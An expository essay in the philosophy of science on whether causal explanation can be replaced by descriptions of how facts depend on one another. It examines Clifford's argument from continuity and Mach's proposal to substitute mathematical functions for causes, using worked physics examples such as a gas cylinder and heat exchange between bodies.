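# Can causal explanation be replaced by descriptions of how facts depend on one another?

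## What would be replaced, and by what

A causal explanation accounts for an event by naming what brought it about. For example, a window broke because a ball hit it, or a patient recovered because an antibiotic killed the bacteria. In the 1870s, the English mathematician William Kingdon Clifford, in a public lecture, and the Austrian physicist Ernst Mach held that science could stop looking for causes. Mach wanted to replace them with mathematical functions. Both thought that once people know exactly how facts depend on one another, they have nothing more to learn by looking for causes. Bertrand Russell joined them in 1913 with an argument from physics. The view that science and philosophy should stop using the notion of cause, and would lose nothing by doing so, is called causal eliminativism.

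A fact, in this debate, is something that is the case at a particular place and time. In physics it is usually a measured value, such as the pressure of the gas in a particular cylinder being 100 kilopascals at noon. A function is a rule that assigns to every value of one quantity exactly one value of another. The height of a stone thrown into the air is a function of time, since the stone has one height at each moment, but time is not a function of height, because the stone passes most heights twice, once going up and once coming down. A law is a general statement of how quantities go together, or of how one state of things follows another. Jonathan Schaffer's *Causation and Laws of Nature* introduces laws by example, as the sort of thing scientists' equations express, such as Newton's laws of motion. Philosophers disagree about what a law amounts to beyond the facts that fall under it.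 According to Gori and Guzzardi's *Ernst Mach*, Mach held that a law has no more real value than all those facts taken together, and that it is useful because one formula saves people from having to list them.

### Hume, Mill and Kirchhoff

David Hume had already raised doubts about causes in his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* of 1748. He looked for the experience that gives people the idea that one event makes another happen, and could not find it in any single case. Someone who watches one billiard ball strike another sees the first ball move and then the second, but no tie between them. Events "seem conjoined, but never connected". After many similar collisions, the observer forms a habit of expecting the second motion on seeing the first. Hume still allowed talk of causes, and defined a cause as an object followed by another, where all objects similar to the first are followed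 by objects similar to the second. He then added, as if restating this, that without the first object the second would never have existed. That is a different claim, because it concerns what would have happened otherwise rather than what regularly happens.

In *A System of Logic, Ratiocinative and Inductive*, John Stuart Mill kept Hume's account of causation as regular succession but amended it. A man eats a certain dish and dies. Death does not always follow eating that dish, but it does always follow eating it in combination with the man's constitution, his health that day and perhaps even the state of the atmosphere. Strictly speaking, the cause is therefore the sum of all the conditions, including negative ones such as the absence of anything that would have prevented the effect. Which condition people call "the" cause depends on what they are talking about. They may say that a stone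 sinks in a pond because the earth attracts it, because it is near enough to the earth, or because it is denser than water. Mill thought these answers equally proper in conversation and equally improper in science.

Mill's other repair answered Thomas Reid's objection that, on Hume's account, night ought to be the cause of day, since it has always come before it. Mill replied that the succession must be unconditional as well as invariable. If the sun stopped rising, night would go on without a day to follow, and if the sun had always stayed above the horizon, there would be day without any night before it. Mill insisted that experience teaches this, and he may be right, but it is again a claim about circumstances that nobody has observed.

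In *Vorlesungen über mathematische Physik* (1876), Gustav Kirchhoff proposed to leave causes out of mechanics altogether. Textbooks defined mechanics as the science of forces, and forces as the causes that produce motions or strive to produce them. Kirchhoff granted that this definition had been useful, but he thought the notions of cause and striving could not be made clear, citing as evidence that physicists disagreed about whether the law of inertia was a result of experience, an axiom or a theorem in need of proof. He said mechanics should instead describe the motions that occur in nature completely and in the simplest way. For a body small enough to treat as a point, the description consists of its three coordinates as functions of time. Often it is simpler to give the starting position and a rule for the velocity at each place and moment, from which one can calculate the rest of the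 path.

Kirchhoff kept using the word "force" as shorthand, provided that every sentence about forces could be translated into equations. He wanted the obscurity gone, even if that meant narrowing what mechanics sets out to do. Clifford and Mach did not get their views from him. Mach later recalled that he had voiced his own before Kirchhoff's famous sentence appeared, and that they met with little sympathy and much contradiction.

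### One gas, three descriptions

A dependence description is any statement of how the values of some quantities are related to the values of others, made without using the word "cause". Different kinds of dependence description let a person do different things with them.

A cylinder sealed by a piston holds 1 litre of gas at 100 kilopascals (kPa), roughly atmospheric pressure. It stands in a water bath kept at a constant temperature. Someone pushes the piston in until the gas fills half a litre, clamps it there, and waits for the extra heat to pass into the bath. The pressure is now 200 kPa.

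An observer who knew no physics could write down pairs of volume and pressure readings: 1 litre with 100 kPa, 0.8 litres with 125 kPa, 0.5 litres with 200 kPa. This is an association, a dependence description that records only which values occur together and how often. It can be used to guess the pressure when the volume is 0.5 litres. If nobody has stopped the piston at 0.6 litres, the record contains no pressure for that volume, though the observer could reasonably guess one between those recorded at 0.5 and 0.8 litres. The frequencies depend on the operator's habits as much as on the gas. If the operator usually leaves the piston at 0.5 litres, 200 kPa will be the most common reading.

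In every pair the two numbers multiply to 100, so the observer can replace the list with the equation pV = 100, where p is the pressure in kPa and V the volume in litres. This equation is symmetric, meaning that it can be solved for any of its quantities and gives none of them priority. It can be written as p = 100/V or V = 100/p. It also covers volumes nobody has tried (at 0.6 litres the pressure should be about 167 kPa), and it no longer reflects the operator's habits. Unlike in the case of the thrown stone, each quantity is a function of the other, so the mathematics doesn't indicate which one to start from.

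Yet the person at the piston sets the volume, and the pressure follows. Expressing this requires a directed equation, called a structural equation in work on causal models, which is read as a rule for computing the quantity on the left from those on the right, and not the reverse. With an arrow in place of the equals sign, it becomes p ← 100/V. The arithmetic is the same, but the arrow changes which inferences a person may draw about a deliberate alteration. Suppose someone clamps the piston at 1 litre and raises the pressure to 200 kPa by pumping in more gas. Anyone who then solved pV = 100 for the volume would expect half a litre. But the volume is still 1 litre, and the equation no longer holds, because its constant depended on the amount of gas.

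The arrow's direction depends on the setup around the gas. If the cylinder stands upright and weights rest on a freely sliding piston, the load fixes the pressure, and the gas expands or contracts until V = 100/p. The directed equation is then V ← 100/p, with the arrow running from pressure to volume instead of from volume to pressure, although the pairs of readings and the symmetric equation are the same as before. Choosing the direction therefore requires knowledge of how the piston is clamped, loaded or moved, which pV = 100 does not contain.

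An eliminativist could answer that clamps and weights obey equations too, so a large enough description would cover them. It is much less obvious that adding more symmetric equations would ever give dependence a direction. Antony Eagle (2023), in *Causal Fictionalism*, suggests that causal models need constraints that go beyond physics, and sees a difficulty in treating those constraints as further ingredients of the world, since physics is supposed to be complete without them. The proposal to replace causes is therefore bold if it uses only associations or symmetric equations. It is much safer if it uses directed equations, but a critic can then say that their direction is the old notion of cause in a new notation.

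### Dropping the word, defining the fact, denying the fact

People who say that science can do without causes may mean any of three things, and evidence for one often does not support another.

People who propose the replacement may mean only that we can drop the word "cause". The French philosopher Auguste Comte refused to use it, and Mill regarded this as a dispute about terminology, because Comte still investigated the antecedents that other people called causes. Mill also objected that the refusal left Comte with no term for the difference between the night that precedes the day and the sun that makes it day, and he believed that the rules of scientific inference depend on that difference. A writer can avoid the word and still keep the notion. "Push", "melt" and "kill" are causal verbs, and a recipe contains many causal claims even if the word "cause" never appears in it.

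Or they may mean that causal facts can be defined from dependences. Hoffmann-Kolss (2025), in Yafeng Shan's *Alternative Approaches to Causation*, gives the traditional form of such a reduction: C is a cause of E if and only if X, where X states conditions without relying on any causal notion. Hume's definition has this form, with regular succession as X. Causes would still exist after a successful reduction, just as lightning still exists now that physicists have identified it as an electrical discharge.

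Schaffer defends a looser kind of reduction. He accepts that every attempt to fill in X has run into counterexamples, and he doubts that anyone will do better. But he attributes this to the nature of human concepts, most of which resist definition, and maintains that causation is still nothing over and above the pattern of events, as a film is nothing over and above its frames. He may well be right, but his view is little help to anyone who wants to replace causal statements, because people must be able to write down and use a replacement, and Schaffer allows that the full definition might be infinitely long.

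The boldest proposal is that there are no causal facts. Van't Hoff (2022), in *In defense of causal eliminativism*, calls this claim about the world "eliminativism", a label others use for advice about what to stop saying. On this view, events are related by complicated patterns of probability but not by any further causal relation, so every statement of the form "this caused that" is false. The argument starts from Mill's point that an event has countless conditions, only a few of which people call causes. In an example van't Hoff takes from Hartry Field, the concept of cause would lose its point if Sam's prayer were as much a cause of the fire going out as Sara aiming a hose at it. Mill concluded that the real cause is the whole set of conditions, whereas eliminativists conclude that nothing in the world fits the concept, because nothing in physics singles out a few of the conditions.

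It can be hard to tell reduction from elimination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* describes the same problem in the philosophy of mind. On one reading, Richard Rorty held that talk of sensations is really about brain states, just as talk of Zeus's thunderbolts is really about electrical discharges. We could say that science discovered what the thunderbolts were, or that it discovered there were none, depending on how much of the old idea must survive for the old name to apply. Someone who denies that there are causal facts can also keep using causal language. Eagle holds that causation is not a relation of fundamental physics but is indispensable in practice, and explores treating causal talk as a useful fiction.

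### What "without loss" would require

Causal statements do at least four jobs, and the gas example illustrates most of them. They help people predict that the pressure will be 200 kPa when the piston is at half a litre. They also help people choose actions, such as pushing the piston in to get 200 kPa. Heinrich Hertz (1910), in *Die Prinzipien der Mechanik*, first published in 1894, joined these two jobs when he wrote that knowledge of nature should let us foresee future experience so that we can arrange what we do now. The jobs are still different, since a person may forecast rain perfectly and be unable to prevent it. Van't Hoff concedes that everyone, including eliminativists, must tell effective strategies from ineffective ones. For example, opening an umbrella is a better way to stay dry than leaving it shut.

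Causal statements also explain. The pressure doubled because the piston went in, and hardly anyone would accept the reverse explanation, although each change can be calculated from the other. Causal statements also single out what was responsible. Mill observed that when a chairman's casting vote carries a bill, people sometimes call that vote the cause of all the law's effects. It contributed no more than any other vote in favour, but they want to insist on the chairman's responsibility. Similarly, if a sentinel leaves his post and the enemy surprises the army, a court martial will want to question him even though his absence did not create the enemy or put the soldiers to sleep.

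A dependence description replaces causal statements without loss if someone with the description and no other causal knowledge can do each of these jobs as well as someone with the causal statements. Readers can easily bring in outside knowledge without noticing. For example, someone who reads pV = 100 beside a drawing of a piston already knows that pushing the piston in reduces the volume, and will infer that the change in volume causes the change in pressure. Each of the four jobs needs a separate verdict, because a description that is perfect for forecasting may be useless for deciding what to do.

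An eliminativist can refuse a job on the ground that science never had to do it. Such a refusal may be reasonable, but it is different from doing the job by other means. Kirchhoff came close to refusing when he accepted a narrower task for mechanics. He required a complete description to leave no question about the motions unanswered. Whether it must answer "where would the stone be now if nobody had thrown it?" therefore depends on whether that is a question about the motions.

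## Clifford's argument from continuity

In *On Theories of the Physical Forces*, a discourse at the Royal Institution on 18 February 1870, Clifford based his case against causes on the motion of a single particle. He held that anyone who knows completely how the particle is moving at one moment can calculate where it was and will be at every other moment. This is false on the assumptions he stated, though a stronger assumption would make it true. Even then, he would need a further premise to infer from our ability to calculate everything that there are no causes.

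### "Why" and "what"

Clifford began with a scene in Goethe's *Faust*. Faust is translating "In the beginning was the Word", and he tries "Thought" and then "Force" in place of "Word" before settling on "Deed". Clifford took these four words as stages of opinion about what is fundamental. He said that most scientific thinking of his day had reached the third stage, which treats force as the fundamental fact, and that the fourth was close behind. In the fourth stage, force disappears and only what happens is left.

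Clifford connected the change with two questions: "Why do things happen?", which lies outside science, and "What is it precisely that does happen?", which science always tries to answer. He left open whether asking "why" about physical events is a real question or only a string of words with a question mark after it. But he was certain that a scientist who says "why" means "what".

This opening also contains the broadest statement of Clifford's conclusion, that continuity involves "such an interdependence of the facts of the universe" that nobody may call one fact, or set of facts, the cause of another. The wording may not be his own, because the Royal Institution's *Proceedings* printed the opening paragraphs as a third-person report, and the editors who later reprinted the discourse thought that somebody had shortened them. The rest of the discourse, which is in the first person, supports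 a narrower conclusion.

### From position to Taylor's theorem

Suppose someone walks at four miles an hour and gradually speeds up to six. Clifford observed that nearly everyone would say there was an instant at which the speed was exactly four and five-eighths, and that in saying so they assume motion is continuous. He regarded whether motion is continuous as a question of fact, so he described what the world would be like if it were not.

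Clifford's model was the "wheel of life", a toy in which a strip of drawings spins inside a cylinder with slits. The viewer sees a man roll a ball down a slope, although each drawing is still and there are no drawings of the positions in between. Real motion could be similar. Space might have a limited number of positions and time a limited number of instants, so that a speck exists at one place for an instant, vanishes, and reappears slightly further on. If the steps were small enough, nobody would notice. Speeds would jump as well, so a walker could go from four miles an hour to six without ever walking at four and five-eighths. Clifford had no doubt that people perceive motion in separate glimpses, but he set out to see what would follow if the motion itself were continuous.

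He then defined a series of points. The first, N, moves along a line in any way. The second, N₁, moves so that its distance from a fixed mark always equals N's velocity, like a gauge in a railway carriage whose mercury stands at 17 inches when the train is going 17 miles an hour. The third, N₂, represents N₁'s velocity in the same way, and that velocity is N's acceleration. N₃ represents how fast the acceleration is changing, and the series may continue forever.

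Clifford defined perfect continuity to mean that none of these points ever jumps. A point that jumped would move a finite distance in no time. Its rate of change would then be infinite, which would send the next point in the series off to infinity. He therefore also stated the hypothesis as the condition that there is "no infinite change of any order".

Clifford said that the positions of N, N₁, N₂ and the rest are properties of N's motion at one moment, whatever happens afterwards. Similarly, a marble dropped on the floor has a definite speed when it lands, even though it goes no further. Anyone who knows the particle's complete state at a given moment knows all these positions.

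The last step is Taylor's theorem, which Clifford said he would state "dogmatically", meaning without proof. In modern notation, let x, v, a and j be the particle's position, velocity, acceleration and rate of change of acceleration at time t. Its position after a further time h is then

x(t + h) = x + vh + ah²/2 + jh³/6 + …

with one term for every point in the series. A stone thrown straight up at 20 metres a second, with gravity slowing it by 10 metres a second every second, has v = 20 and a = −10, and all the later terms are zero. After one second it is 20 − 5 = 15 metres up. A negative h gives earlier positions.

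Clifford concluded that the present state of any particle, such as one at the tip of his tongue, is "an infallible record of the eternal past, an infallible prediction of the eternal future". On this view, when the solar system was still a cloud of vapour, someone who knew everything about one of its particles could have predicted that the particle would now be part of the moon and circling the earth. Clifford challenged his audience to find room in this for causes and the question "why?".

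### A particle that starts from rest

Take a particle that obeys Clifford's condition. It stays at x = 0 until t = 0, and from then on it follows

x = exp(−1/t),

where exp(y) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power y. With x in metres and t in seconds, the particle has moved about 0.37 metres by t = 1.

Its velocity after t = 0 is exp(−1/t)/t². As t approaches zero, dividing by t² makes this larger, but exp(−1/t) shrinks faster than any power of t. The velocity is about 0.0045 metres a second at t = 0.1 and about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁰ at t = 0.01. The acceleration and every later rate of change are also exp(−1/t) multiplied by powers of 1/t, so they too fall smoothly to zero at the start, and none of Clifford's points jumps or goes to infinity.

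At t = 0, the particle's position, velocity, acceleration and all higher derivatives are zero. Every term in Taylor's formula is therefore zero, so the formula gives x = 0 for all later times, which is wrong by 37 centimetres after one second. A particle that stays at rest for ever has exactly the same complete state at t = 0, so any rule that starts from this state alone must give both particles the same future. The state does not determine the past either. If a particle glides to a stop in the reverse of this motion, its state once it has stopped is the same as if it had never moved.

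Mathematicians now distinguish two kinds of function that Clifford treated as one. A function is smooth if it has rates of change of every order at every moment. It is analytic if its Taylor series at each moment adds up to the function itself over some stretch of time around that moment. Every analytic function is smooth, but a function that stays at 0 until t = 0, representing a period of rest, and then equals exp(−1/t) is smooth without being analytic.

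This was already known in 1870. Augustin-Louis Cauchy had used a very similar function, exp(−1/x²), in his calculus textbook of 1823, where he showed that it has the same series at x = 0 as a function that is zero everywhere. The example counted against Joseph-Louis Lagrange's proposal to define rates of change using such series. In *On the Error of a Received Principle of Analysis* (1830), William Rowan Hamilton used the same function to refute the belief that any function vanishing along with its variable can be written as a series of powers. He said that important theories rested on this belief and that, as far as he knew, nobody had questioned it. The following year, in *Note to a Paper on the Error of a Received Principle*, he acknowledged that Cauchy had already used the function to show what Clifford's argument overlooks, that all the rates of change can vanish at a point without the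 function vanishing elsewhere.

Clifford's argument works if we add an assumption. He required each point in his series to stay at a finite distance, but he did not limit how quickly the distances may grow from one point to the next. Suppose that, over any limited stretch of time, there are constants C and R such that the nth rate of change never exceeds C·n!/Rⁿ, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The motion is then analytic, and its state at one moment determines the rest. The calculation may need several stages. For x = 1/(1 + t²), the series taken at t = 0 has no finite sum from t = 1 onward, but someone can use it to find the state at t = 0.9 and start again from there, which takes them past t = 2.

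This stronger assumption, that all motion is analytic, excludes the quite ordinary case in which an influence on a particle is completely absent and then begins. Suppose a marble is lying on a table and, at noon, a finger starts to push it so gently that neither the force nor any of its rates of change jumps. All of them were zero right up to noon, so they are still zero at noon, and the marble's complete state at that moment is the same whether or not the finger is about to push. Any smooth push that begins at a definite time produces motion of the same kind as exp(−1/t).

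Clifford's falling marble raises the same difficulty. Suppose two marbles are falling an inch above a floor, one of them over an open trapdoor. If their complete states are the same, his rule gives them the same future, but only one is about to stop. The rule can work only if the floor has already affected the motion of the marble above it.

Clifford could reply that it has. Under Newton's law of gravitation every piece of matter pulls on every other at all times, so the floor and the finger were always acting on the marble. This is a good reply, since point masses that attract one another by Newton's law do follow analytic paths as long as they don't collide. But in that case the marble's motion holds information about the floor because gravitation relates the two bodies, and continuity alone would not have supplied that information.

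### Laplace's different hypothesis

Clifford warned his audience not to confuse his claim with a more familiar one, that complete knowledge of the position and velocity of every body in the universe would be enough to determine their positions at any other time. He said the familiar claim depends on an entirely different hypothesis and concerns the universe as a whole, whereas his own was about every part of it, however small.

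The familiar claim is usually credited to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces in nature and the position of everything in it. If it could also analyse these data mathematically, it would know the past and future as well as the present. Laplace did not mention velocities, but Marij van Strien (2021), in *Was physics ever deterministic?*, finds a more careful statement in earlier work by the Jesuit mathematician Roger Boscovich, who included them and specified that the forces must be continuous. Laplace's version became famous only after the physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond popularised it in an 1872 lecture, two years after Clifford's discourse.

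Laplace's intelligence needs only the position and velocity of each particle, but it needs them for every particle in the universe, and it must also know the forces. Clifford's calculator can ignore the forces and needs to know about only one particle, but it must know infinitely many rates of change for that particle. The finger that pushes a marble at noon is therefore a problem for Clifford but not for Laplace, whose intelligence also knows about the particles in the finger.

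Laplace also drew the opposite conclusion about causes. He wrote that we should regard the present state of the universe as the effect of its previous state and the cause of the next. According to van Strien's *Continuity, Causality and Determinism in Mathematical Physics* (2014), Laplace could not have derived his determinism from the equations of mechanics, because the study of when such equations have only one solution began with Cauchy in the 1820s. (Some have more than one, as Norton's dome shows.) His reason for determinism was that nothing can begin to exist without a cause to produce it.

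Clifford argued from continuity that there are no causes, but earlier writers had used continuity to argue for causes. Johann Bernoulli argued in 1727 that if a body could jump from rest to motion without passing through the speeds in between, there would be no reason for it to take up one new state instead of another. The *Encyclopédie* of Diderot and d'Alembert argued similarly that the reason for each state must lie in the state immediately before it, with no gap between them. In Van Strien's reconstruction, Laplace also relied on continuity to get from the principle that everything has a cause to the conclusion that each state of the universe causes the next.

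Determinism can also be defined without mentioning causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines it as the thesis that, given how things are at one time, natural law fixes how they go afterwards. Laplace and an eliminativist could both accept this definition, though Laplace could add that the earlier state produces the later one.

### From calculation to the absence of causes

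If all motion is analytic, anyone with complete knowledge of a particle at one moment could calculate its whole history. Clifford inferred from this that "the facts of one time are not the cause of the facts of another", since a single statement includes the facts of all times and connects them.

The calculation runs equally well in both directions, so we can't use it to identify which facts are causes and which are effects. But it doesn't follow that none of them are causes or effects. We can also use the gas equation pV = 100 to calculate either pressure or volume from the other, although the person at the piston sets the volume. If an investigator could work out a ball's whole flight from the positions of the broken glass, nobody would conclude that the ball had not broken the window.

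Clifford needs a further premise, roughly that once people can calculate every fact from every other, a statement about causes adds nothing. This is plausible for forecasting. A person who already knows where the moon will be on any date cannot improve the forecast by learning what keeps it in orbit. The dispute is over whether the premise also holds for choosing actions, explaining and assigning responsibility, and Clifford offered no argument about those.

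The calculation also connects only the moments in one particle's history, whereas most causal statements connect different things, such as a ball and a window, or the earth and the moon. Continuity implies almost nothing about those connections. If one particle moves in a circle and another in a straight line, both motions are analytic, and each would still be analytic if the other particle stood still or did not exist. So the hypothesis allows a world in which nothing influences anything else. The "interdependence of the facts of the universe" in the third-person report is a much stronger claim than the argument supports.

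Clifford asked why the moon's acceleration varies inversely as the square of its distance from the earth, and answered, "There is no why". He suggested that the fact probably amounts to saying that the continuous motion of one body does not interfere with that of another, but he did not show how the inverse-square law would follow from this. "Interfere" is also a causal verb, or at least needs a noncausal translation, which he didn't supply.

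Clifford ended by mentioning a second hypothesis, continuity in space, which he admitted was less widely held. Just as every second contains the whole history of a particle, he said, every point of space contains the state of the universe. This hypothesis would connect different things, but it would need the same repair as before, because a quantity spread through space can be zero throughout one region and rise smoothly from zero beyond its edge. If the repair worked, the result would be closer to the mutual dependence of all phenomena that Mach had in mind, but the inference from calculation to the absence of causes would be no stronger.

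### Exactness, explanation and the word "cause"

Clifford returned to the subject on 19 August 1872 in *On the Aims and Instruments of Scientific Thought*, a lecture to the British Association in Brighton. This time he defined scientific thought by its use, as applying past experience to new circumstances by means of an observed uniformity in the order of events. An engineer who builds a roof on an approved pattern needs only technical skill, but Fleeming Jenkin was thinking scientifically when he worked out how much material each part of a new kind of roof would need before anyone had built one. Clifford called scientific thought "the guide of action", so he could hardly deny that helping people choose actions was part of science.

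Clifford also asked what it means to call a law exact. A grocer who says that a bag holds exactly a pound of sugar means that his scales can't detect a difference. A chemist means the same, but with much better scales. A mathematician means that no difference would show even under infinite magnification. Knowing that a law is exact in the mathematician's sense would take the equivalent of "an infinite observation", and Clifford thought nobody yet knew this of any law. He applied the point even to geometry. For all anyone knew, the sum of the angles of a triangle with sides as long as the distance from the sun to Alpha Centauri might differ from two right angles by as much as ten degrees.

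This doubt weakens the discourse of 1870. Its argument requires motion and its infinite series of rates of change to be continuous in the mathematician's sense, and the calculator to know every rate without error. At t = 0.01 the particle that follows exp(−1/t) has moved about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ metres, and no instrument could distinguish it from a particle at rest. Clifford had called continuity a hypothesis from the start, and his wheel of life showed that a world of tiny jumps could look the same as a continuous one. By the standard he set at Brighton, nobody knew whether the record in each particle was infallible.

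One of his examples was the gas law behind pV = 100. He said it could not be absolutely exact, because the pressure is the combined effect of an enormous number of molecules hitting the walls, and the law describes only their average. He also used the law to illustrate his view that to explain something is to describe the unfamiliar as made up of the familiar. A single particle flying back and forth between two parallel walls hits each wall twice as often when the distance between them is halved, and the same is true for millions of particles flying in all directions. Clifford disagreed with Mill, who also counted bringing a fact under a general law as an explanation. For Clifford, saying that the moon is a falling body that keeps missing the earth explains its motion, but saying that a body falls because of gravitation does not explain the fall.

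This fits Clifford's view that a scientist's "why" means "what", since the explanation of the gas law is a more detailed account of what happens in the cylinder. But the explanation is not obviously free of causes, because it begins with somebody moving the walls and includes particles striking them and rebounding.

Clifford reported that the word "cause" has sixty-four meanings in Plato and forty-eight in Aristotle. Following the historian George Grote, he suggested how people arrive at such meanings. Someone asks about a scarecrow, learns that a man made it to frighten birds, and concludes that everything has a purpose. Someone else sees a rotating brush at a hairdresser's, finds a man turning a handle, and concludes that there is always a man turning a handle. When they meet an event that doesn't fit, they call its cause an unknowable mystery. Clifford compared this to calling the nervous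 system of his umbrella a mystery, when the umbrella doesn't have one.

Clifford concluded that not everything has a cause, and that he had never seen one meaning of "cause" that fairly applied to the whole order of nature. This is much weaker than his 1870 claim that the facts of one time do not cause the facts of another. It allows people to say that the man at the handle makes the brush turn, as long as they don't assume that someone must also turn the planets.

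## Mach's proposal to replace cause with mathematical function

Clifford told his audience to stop asking for causes but offered them little to use instead. Mach proposed replacing the concept of cause with the mathematical concept of function. In chapter V of *The Analysis of Sensations*, which he first published in 1886 and kept expanding, he recalled that he had made this proposal long before and referred readers to his 1872 essay on the conservation of energy. By a function he meant the dependence of phenomena, or more accurately of their characteristics, on one another. He complained that in the traditional view a dose of effect follows a dose of cause, as in a pharmacy, although nature is seldom so simple that anyone can point to one cause and one effect.

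### From all the conditions to no causes

In 1872 Mach still wrote about causes. Fay (2023) points out in *Mach's Principle and Mach's Hypotheses* that Mach defined the cause of a phenomenon as the totality of the phenomena on which it depends, which is close to Mill's sum of conditions. Mach used this definition to correct Archimedes, who had argued that a balance with equal weights at equal distances stays level because there is no reason for it to turn one way rather than the other. Mach said there is a reason it stays level, which is that the whole arrangement determines a single outcome, in this case that nothing happens.

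Mach discussed the same balance in *The Science of Mechanics* in 1883 without using the word "cause". He now said that people who find the result self-evident forget how much experience they are relying on. They have learned that the distances of the weights from the pivot matter, while the colours of the arms and the position of the spectator do not. Later in the book he wrote that there is no cause or effect in nature, and that people pick out as cause and effect whatever matters to them when they reproduce a fact in thought.

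Fay finds that the argument about the balance hardly changed between the two books, although the vocabulary did. In 1883 the conditions still "determine" that the balance stays at rest. The verb can mean "find out", as when a shopkeeper determines the weight of some apples with a spring scale, or "fix", as when that weight determines how far the spring stretches. A function lets people find out one value from another, but Mach's critics doubted that it captures the second meaning.

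### "Nature exists once only"

Mach explained why he thought people could outgrow the idea of cause in an address to the Imperial Academy of Sciences in Vienna on 25 May 1882, which he reprinted in *Popular Scientific Lectures*. He held that laws save people the effort of listing facts, a view known as the economy of thought. For example, the law of sines saves them from listing the angles at which light bends on entering water. A law also contains less than the facts, because it leaves out everything that doesn't matter for the purpose at hand.

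Mach regarded cause and effect as cruder aids to memory. He called them "salient features" of an event that help people reproduce it mentally, and said they lose importance as the event becomes familiar. In his view, the connection between them seems necessary only because people are used to filling the gap with intermediate steps they know well.

This may be a good account of why people look for causes, but it doesn't show that there are none. The novelist Robert Musil made this point in his doctoral dissertation, *Beitrag zur Beurteilung der Lehren Machs* (1908). He argued that the success of a biological and psychological account of how knowledge grows proves nothing about other questions, such as whether causes exist. A belief can save effort and also be true, as when we remember the temperature at which water boils.

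Mach also made a more direct argument in the address. People who say that like causes have like effects assume that like circumstances recur, but "Nature exists once only", and no two situations are exactly alike. We treat situations as alike by ignoring their differences. Mach concluded that the mutual dependence of certain features exists only in the mind.

Mach's argument that there are no causes because nature never repeats exactly would also rule out laws of nature, since, as Musil noticed, a law also states a constant connection. It would rule out functions too, because nobody can apply the law of sines without treating different rays of light as alike. Mach could accept this and say that functions are merely better tools than causes. But then he needs another reason to prefer them, because the uniqueness of nature counts equally against both.

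Mach used the same idea to rule out some questions about what would have happened. He wrote in 1883 that there are not two universes, one with the earth at rest and one with it rotating, so nobody may say how things would be if the earth did not rotate. This caution is reasonable for the universe as a whole, which nobody can compare with another. But we can still say where a stone would have landed if someone had thrown it harder, because people have thrown many other stones to compare it with. Mach himself said that Galileo's laws give directions for reproducing in thought all possible motions of falling bodies, and most of those motions never happen.

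Mach called the things that functions relate "elements": colours, sounds, pressures, temperatures, times and whatever else investigators have not yet divided further. He held that a body is a relatively stable group of elements, with nothing behind it that could have a power to act. But people can use Mach's functions without accepting his elements, since an equation between two temperatures is the same whatever a temperature ultimately is.

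### Two gravitating masses

Mach's first example in *The Analysis of Sensations* is gravitation. According to the "old formula", if a mass B comes near a mass A, A moves towards B. The formula leaves out B's motion towards A and the effect of every other mass on both.

In suitable units, two bodies each give the other an acceleration equal to their own mass divided by the square of the distance between them. If A has a mass of 1, B has a mass of 3, and they are one unit apart, then A accelerates towards B at 3 and B accelerates towards A at 1, and neither acceleration comes first. Mach said that masses determine accelerations in one another, and that the accelerations are therefore given as soon as the masses are.

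Mach even defined mass by such accelerations. In the version that Gori and Guzzardi set out, A is the unit and B's mass is A's acceleration divided by B's, which here gives 3/1 = 3. Anyone who then says that A accelerates more because B has more mass is partly, but not entirely, repeating the definition. Musil pointed out that an experimenter can compare a body with many different partners and will always have to assign it the same mass. This suggests that the mass belongs more closely to the body than to any particular partner.

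Mach added that we can infer later velocities and positions from the accelerations. But people measure time by a motion, ultimately the rotation of the earth, so A's position at a given time is its position when the earth has turned by a given amount. He concluded that physics is left with positions that depend on one another. Suppose A and B start from rest 4 units apart. A always moves three times as far as B, so they meet when A has moved 3 units and B has moved 1. The equation s_A = 3s_B, where s is the distance each has moved, doesn't include time, and we can solve it for either distance.

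The equation also gives less information than the accelerations did. It still holds if a spring pushes the two masses apart, so we cannot tell from it whether they are approaching each other. And if someone holds A still, B begins to move and the equation fails. Mach could add the person holding A and the ground as further masses, much as an eliminativist could add the clamps and weights around the gas, but then he would have to extend the description whenever somebody interfered. Russell later used gravitating bodies in a similar argument against causes.

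### The sun and the warmed body

The second example is harder for Mach because the dependence seems to go one way. The sun, S, shines through a medium on a body, K, and K gets warmer, but nobody says that K warms the sun.

Mach replied that if S and K were alone and in direct contact, their changes would be simultaneous and each would determine the other. We can write this as a pair of equations. Let T_S and T_K be the temperatures of two bodies with equal heat capacities, and let dT/dt mean the rate at which a temperature changes, in degrees per minute:

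dT_S/dt = −(T_S − T_K)

dT_K/dt = T_S − T_K

If S is at 100 degrees and K at 0, S starts to cool at 100 degrees a minute while K warms at the same rate, and both approach 50. Exchanging the letters S and K gives the same pair of equations, so neither body has a special role in them.

According to Mach, the dependence looks one-way in real life because of the intermediate links in the medium, A and B, which affect many other things besides K. To see how this works, place S, A, B and K in a row, in surroundings that stay at 0 degrees. Each body exchanges heat with its neighbours and with the surroundings, at a rate equal to the difference in temperature, and a heater inside S supplies heat at a rate h:

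dT_S/dt = h − (T_S − T_A) − T_S

dT_A/dt = (T_S − T_A) − (T_A − T_B) − T_A

dT_B/dt = (T_A − T_B) − (T_B − T_K) − T_B

dT_K/dt = (T_B − T_K) − T_K

With h = 21, the temperatures settle at 13, 5, 2 and 1 degrees. K sends heat back along the row, but hardly any reaches S. If someone kept K at 0 degrees with ice, S would settle at about 12.92 degrees instead of 13, so K's warmth adds less than a tenth of a degree to S, whereas S makes K one degree warmer. With six intermediate bodies instead of two, S would have to be at 610 degrees to keep K at 1, and K's warmth would add less than two thousandths of a degree to S.

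The row also produces a delay. If everything starts at 0 degrees and somebody switches on the heater, then six seconds later S has warmed by about 1.9 degrees and K by less than a ten-thousandth of a degree. K warms up after S even though each equation relates quantities at a single moment.

Mach made the same point about a gunshot in *Knowledge and Error* (1905), in a passage that Musil quotes. The target doesn't return the powder's work to the gun. It may instead send splinters flying, so the chain continues along a different path. A process made of simultaneous and reversible links need not be instantaneous or reversible. Sunlight is an extreme case. If a body as far from the sun as the earth scattered sunlight evenly in all directions, only about five millionths of that light would return to the sun.

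Mach was therefore right that mutual exchanges can add up to something that looks like one-way causation. But the links don't determine the direction. If we move the heater from S to K, the temperatures settle at 1, 2, 5 and 13, and the same links make K look like the cause and S the effect. The only difference is which equation contains h. Mach could include the heater's fuel among the elements, but the direction would then come from the setup, as it did with the gas, and not from the laws of heat exchange.

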